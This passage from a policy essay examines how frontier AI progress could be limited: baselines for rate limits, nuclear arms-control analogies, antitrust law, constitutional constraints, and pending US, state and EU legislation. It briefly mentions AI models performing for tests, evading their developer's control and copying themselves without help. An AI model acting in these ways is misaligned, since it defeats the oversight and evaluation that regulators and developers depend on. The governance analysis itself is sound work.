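A duty to seek review after a significant change also needs a reference version, usually the last one reviewers examined, so that small updates are counted together. The comparison can be cruder than under a rate limit because a significant change leads to review rather than a ban. OpenAI could measure change with its own loss and Anthropic with its own index, as long as neither changed its method between versions.

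The next table sets out what a checker needs for each kind of rule.

| Rule | Agreed definitions and units | Common scale | Reference version | A likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named method | Yes | No | No | Whether a web page containing code counts as code |
| Fixed cap on compute | Yes | No | No | Whether discarded attempts in reinforcement learning count |
| Capability ceiling for all developers | Yes | Yes | No | Whether every model had the same tools and time |
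| Limit on the rate of improvement | Yes | Only if the allowance must mean the same for everyone | Yes | Which earlier model to use |
| Duty to seek review after a significant change | Yes | No | Yes | How large a change is significant |

Some limits on enhancement can therefore work without a shared baseline. The last three rules do need one, but a ceiling needs a different kind from the other two. Developers could start saving reference versions today without agreeing on a common scale.

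### Who gains from each kind of limit

The choice between a ceiling and a rate limit also affects which developer ends up ahead. In a hypothetical case, developer A's model scores 0.76 on a test of pretraining loss and developer B's scores 0.82 on the same test, so A is ahead by 0.06. The table compares three rules, assuming that each developer improves as far as the rule allows.

| Rule | A's final loss | B's final loss | A's remaining lead |
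|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may go below 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Each may improve by 0.04 on its own starting point | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| As above, but anyone may catch up with A's starting point | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The common floor lets B catch up completely. If both companies could lower their loss by 0.04 a year, A would reach the floor after one year and B after two and a half, so only B would advance for eighteen months. B might reach the floor sooner by following A. ChinaTalk compares this to "drafting" in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and saves energy. B would lose that benefit as it caught up.

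The individual allowance preserves A's lead by law and would be even harder on a newcomer. A company at 0.90 that could improve by only 0.04 a year would take four and a half years to reach 0.72, even if its engineers could do it in one. A company with no model would have no starting point. The catch-up rule in the last row reduces this unfairness, but it needs a common scale as well as reference versions, because B has to know where A started.

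A shared baseline is commercially fairer, but its effect on safety is less clear. If two equally advanced companies were stopped at the same limit, each would have reason to fear that the other would exceed it first. A company with a secure lead could take more time on safety, though it might use the lead for something else. A rule that protects the leader would also be hard to accept for people who already suspect Anthropic of seeking a slowdown for its own benefit.

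Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic would be A. If the companies don't know either, they may find it easier to agree on a rule now than after a common test has ranked them. This is a reason to choose the form of the rule before testing the companies. But they may refuse to sign until they know what they would have to give up.

These calculations apply only to companies that the rule binds. If B were a Chinese laboratory outside an American law, it could pass 0.72 while A waited. But ChinaTalk estimates how much China depends on American models and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily reaching an agreement with China. If that is right, American regulators do not need China to accept a common scale before they act.

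### The comparison with arms control

Writers on AI verification often draw on nuclear treaties. Baker's report is a detailed study of how countries checked compliance with such treaties and how far the same approach could work for AI. Baker and colleagues later based their four checks on a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

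Nuclear agreements, like rules on AI, differ in how much of a starting record they need. Inspectors can check a complete ban on nuclear tests without an inventory of weapons, because a network of 300 sensor stations can detect the sound waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces. To check a limit on the size of tests, they need a way to calibrate their measurements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on past explosions so that each could estimate the yields of the other's tests from seismic signals.

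Treaties on missile stocks could begin with declarations. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, each side listed its missiles and their locations. Each side's inspectors then checked the other's list in "baseline inspections" in the summer of 1988, and later confirmed that the other side had destroyed what it had declared.

IAEA inspectors also depend on a record of the starting amount when they check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Suppose a country declares 100 kilograms, receives another 20 and uses 15. Inspectors should then find 105 kilograms. If they find 97, eight are missing, which they could not detect without the initial figure of 100.

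The comparison holds fairly well for compute. Inspectors can count chips, check how many hours each one ran, and look for undeclared work. It holds much less well for capability, because nobody can calculate how capable a model should be from the developer's data, compute and algorithms. An unexpected gain might come from a forbidden method or from luck.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies another difference. Arms inspectors use physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. For example, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No instrument can separate a dangerous model from a safe one in this way, and methods for reading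 a model's internals do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty. These systems also detected every known attempt at a serious violation, although there were few such attempts and the record would not include undiscovered ones. Earlier systems did worse. When the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that countries declared, it repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections. A baseline inspection of an AI company could miss an undeclared cluster in the same way.

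Baker still thinks countries could manage the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale training, provided researchers first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. States might accept less inconvenience for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, though that could change as the risks become more pressing. The history of nuclear arms control also suggests starting with an incomplete system. International inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

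### Whether a shared baseline is worth the cost

Pachocki and others want a common scale. Thezvi reports that Suleyman, at Microsoft, supports a common test set because he considers coordination one of the hardest parts of AI safety. Kaplan objects to relying on loss but writes that he is "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing".

A shared baseline is useful because developers can obey a cap or a ban perfectly while their models keep improving in other ways. Regulators need a common scale to compare that progress across companies, and a reference version to notice when many small changes have added up to a large one. A baseline could also help rivals trust each other. Baker and colleagues warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Trust is a weaker argument for a baseline, though, because it depends on reliable checks,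 which a verified compute cap could provide without measuring capability.

The most immediate drawback is the exposure of secrets, which Anthropic tried to avoid by removing material from METR's assessment. OpenAI acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing its loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argued that loss figures cannot be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. His argument is persuasive for a single number but not for a full reference version, which includes the weights and training code. A company can keep that version itself and let evaluators examine it on site.

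Baselines also go out of date. According to figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.016 between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later. It fell by 0.025 in the seven months between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the unreleased November model, about 2.7 times as fast per month. A rate limit based on the earlier period would have become much stricter in practice, even with the same wording. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability can last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They recommend reassessing limits periodically and using the time gained to prepare defences.

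Developers will also be tempted to manipulate any scale that has legal consequences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and proposes basing oversight on inquiry instead. Developers would find it harder to prepare for investigators who can ask new questions than for a fixed benchmark, but the investigators' findings would also be harder to turn into a limit that means the same thing for every company.

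Negotiating a scale could take too long, given the danger. Hindustan Times questions whether rivals, particularly Anthropic and the developers of models with published weights, would accept any shared cap on loss. In his comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps and, as a second choice, delays before deployment, partly because algorithms would accumulate under a capability limit and a thief who stole them could end the slowdown abruptly. Under the full stop that Davidmanheim prefers, a slow negotiation would delay the companies instead of adding to everyone's risk, but few governments would find a full stop easy to impose.

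A fixed cap on research compute could take effect while negotiators work on a common scale. Developers should start saving reference versions of their models at the same time, because they can't apply a better test, if one is agreed later, to models they have already deleted.

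## Giving the rule legal force

A company that promises to cap its research compute can drop the promise a week later. An agreement with its rivals would be harder to abandon but might be illegal in the United States. A statute would bind every company it covers, but Congress has not passed one, and if it did, courts could strike down parts of it.

### Voluntary accords

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accords with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the agreement is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. An auditor could report that a company was training recklessly, but the agreement gives nobody the power to stop it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that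 a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is no stricter. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

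The US government already has some power to compel companies. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that access resumed on 1 July. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to limiting how a company trains models in the US.

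### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

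The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat joint pacing as a restriction of output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. If the court decided that the agreement was meant only to restrict production, it would be unlikely to uphold it on safety grounds.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might also fail under the rule of reason, because only benefits to competition count. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheap work, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who cites the case as a reason why agencies may not be allowed to offset lost competition with greater safety. The AI companies would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

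The form of the agreement matters a great deal. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. Any company can also slow down or admit embedded evaluators without involving its competitors.

Even agreeing on a common scale carries some antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and training spending as riskier under antitrust law than exchanges about security flaws. An independent body that tested every model and kept the scores confidential would reduce this risk, because the companies would not have to show each other their results.

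AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies publicly agreed to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that several chief executives expressed the same opinion.

### What government involvement would change

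Several existing protections cover cooperation on safety, but none clearly covers an agreement to slow down.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and lower damages if the companies register it | Most agreements that restrict the members' other research |
| Published guidance, such as a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | An explanation of what federal agencies are unlikely to challenge | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs |
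| Business-review letter from the Justice Department | The department's view of one specific plan | The same lawsuits, and a later change of mind |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Immunity for whatever the exemption covers | Anything outside its terms |

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His concern resembles Howard's that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out newcomers. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia also oppose industry-specific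 exceptions in general.

Most of the Chamber's experts also rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of testing and incident reports, which would not slow companies down, but it is much less clear for a limit on the pace of research, which would.

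Informal encouragement from the White House would not by itself make an agreement among the companies lawful. In a 1940 case against the oil company Socony-Vacuum and others, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme to raise prices did not make it lawful, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity. A statute that required each company to stay below a limit would avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

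### What the US Constitution allows

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the legal challenges to two policies. Under "approval regulation", developers would need permission to train or release certain models. Under research classification, the government would make some AI research secret. They think courts would probably accept approval regulation but would hold research classification to a much higher standard.

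The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. The courts accepted that researchers use source code to communicate ideas, but an appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which only instructs a machine. By analogy, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read that way. The case does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

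If the government forbids publication in advance, courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed in 1971, when newspapers were publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded before a district court in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

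Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power comparable to a hydrogen bomb's. The attack on Hugging Face gives the government more evidence than it had then, but the attack was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing and teaching certain research would therefore be very hard to defend in an American court.

A rule that barred companies from using a training method but let researchers write about it should be easier to defend, because it mainly restricts conduct. It would still carry some risk. Mark and Scher warn that if courts treat AI development as speech, an outright ban on development could come close to a classic prior restraint. They consider a licensing system safer if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to the courts, and if it requires the government to justify any refusal.

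Courts would also ask whether the rule targets particular content. A cap of 10^26 FLOP applies regardless of what the model writes about, so the government would probably need to show only that the cap substantially advances an important public interest. A ban on training models to explain biological weapons singles out a subject, so the government might have to show that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That test is demanding, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

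Mark and Scher are less worried about due process and equal protection, because they think courts are unlikely to find that a licensing law treats developers unequally or violates a fundamental right. But a developer might claim that the government had taken away its permission without a fair procedure. A company halfway through an approved training run would have a stronger claim than one that had not yet applied, so the law should specify exactly when a company becomes entitled to proceed.

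An agency would also need clear authority from Congress, because courts are reluctant to infer new powers over major economic questions from old statutes. Even with that authority, its rulemaking might be too slow for AI. Embedded evaluators raise a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who sees a Fourth Amendment problem in Anthropic's provisions for auditors' access to information.

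### Three federal bills

Of the three main bills in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would explicitly let a regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. That version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could have used this power to stop a training run in an emergency, but not to hold back steady progress that posed no immediate threat. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wanted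 the government to have more ways to intervene earlier. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could refuse approval if the company's training method made the model unsafe. But Hashim and colleagues describe no power to limit growth in capability, and a rule that applies only at release would still let the developer use its best models internally.

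The SAFE AI Act would go further. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also empower the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development.

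The quoted wording does not name a measure, so CAISI could count FLOP, use a capability index, or choose something else. The wording also requires companies to "specify" the bounds, so each company might propose its own. In that case, CAISI would need reference versions but not a common scale.

The wording also doesn't mention training methods. Compute and data are clearly inputs, but it is less clear whether a way of scoring a model's answers is one. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would limit how companies develop models, and CAISI could enforce it without measuring what the models can do.

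The draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become 32 times as long in that period.

Anthropic has circulated its own, narrower bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. These conditions would protect companies from a president who wanted to punish them, a risk that Bullock takes seriously.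 But Amodei's own proposal for a 60- to 90-day wait would need a different law.

### Whether any of them will pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

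Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

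### State and European law

The state laws in force or about to take effect require disclosure, but none caps capability or forbids a training method. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

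California's law can make a voluntary limit legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait in its framework, breaking that commitment could be illegal. But $1 million is a small sum for a frontier laboratory, and the company could change the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

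The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act when an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, which might require changes to training, and it can restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not limit how fast capabilities may grow.

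| Measure | Could the regulator limit a training method? | Could it limit growth in capability? | What triggers its duties or powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version: only in an emergency | No general limit | Severe risk from a frontier model or developer | Bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Indirectly, by refusing approval | No explicit limit | Release of an advanced model | Bill, not law |
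| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, through limits on inputs and human oversight | Yes, by a measure CAISI would have to choose | Frontier development | Discussion draft |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for large companies | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Large frontier developers | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | Large frontier developers | Starts in early 2027, audits in 2028 |
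| EU AI Act | Indirectly, by demanding less systemic risk | No explicit limit | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | In force, with Commission enforcement since August |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier safety laws in all three states, but none of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

### What the United States and China have accepted

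The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on training. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

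The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if this agreement were written down, it would restrict how armies use AI and leave companies free to train more capable models. The two governments have not announced a common scale, a compute cap or a right to inspect each other's data centres.

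A formal treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it more easily.

### Defining what is illegal

Whichever kind of law a government chooses, developers need to be able to tell from its wording where the limit is. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September would ban AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. A regulator could not safely test whether an AI can dominate humans. A company could deny that its model was capable of overthrowing the government, and conclusive proof otherwise would come too late.

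*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction would require a judge to predict whether a model could do so. Anthropic's draft gives exact figures for deaths and damage, but a judge would still have to predict whether a model was about to cause that much harm. Uncertain standards also weaken a licensing law in court, because developers cannot tell what they must do to get approval.

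A definition by method, by contrast, tells a developer exactly what is forbidden, but the developer may get the same capability using a different method. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that an agency could easily keep rules based on models' characteristics up to date.

The lawyer proposes instead to ban specific abilities that come before a catastrophe, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help. The post compares these abilities with nuclear thresholds, including 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is inexact because the plutonium figure is a guide that inspectors use to decide how much missing material matters, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement. Tests for abilities such as self-copying are also much less reliable than weighing plutonium.

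Congress could combine the two approaches by limiting named methods or inputs immediately and letting an agency add others when models trained with them show dangerous abilities on a published test. The agency could then act before any harm occurred, and a developer could not escape the law for long by changing its method. The law would also need penalties larger than the profit from breaking it, or companies might treat the fines as a business expense.
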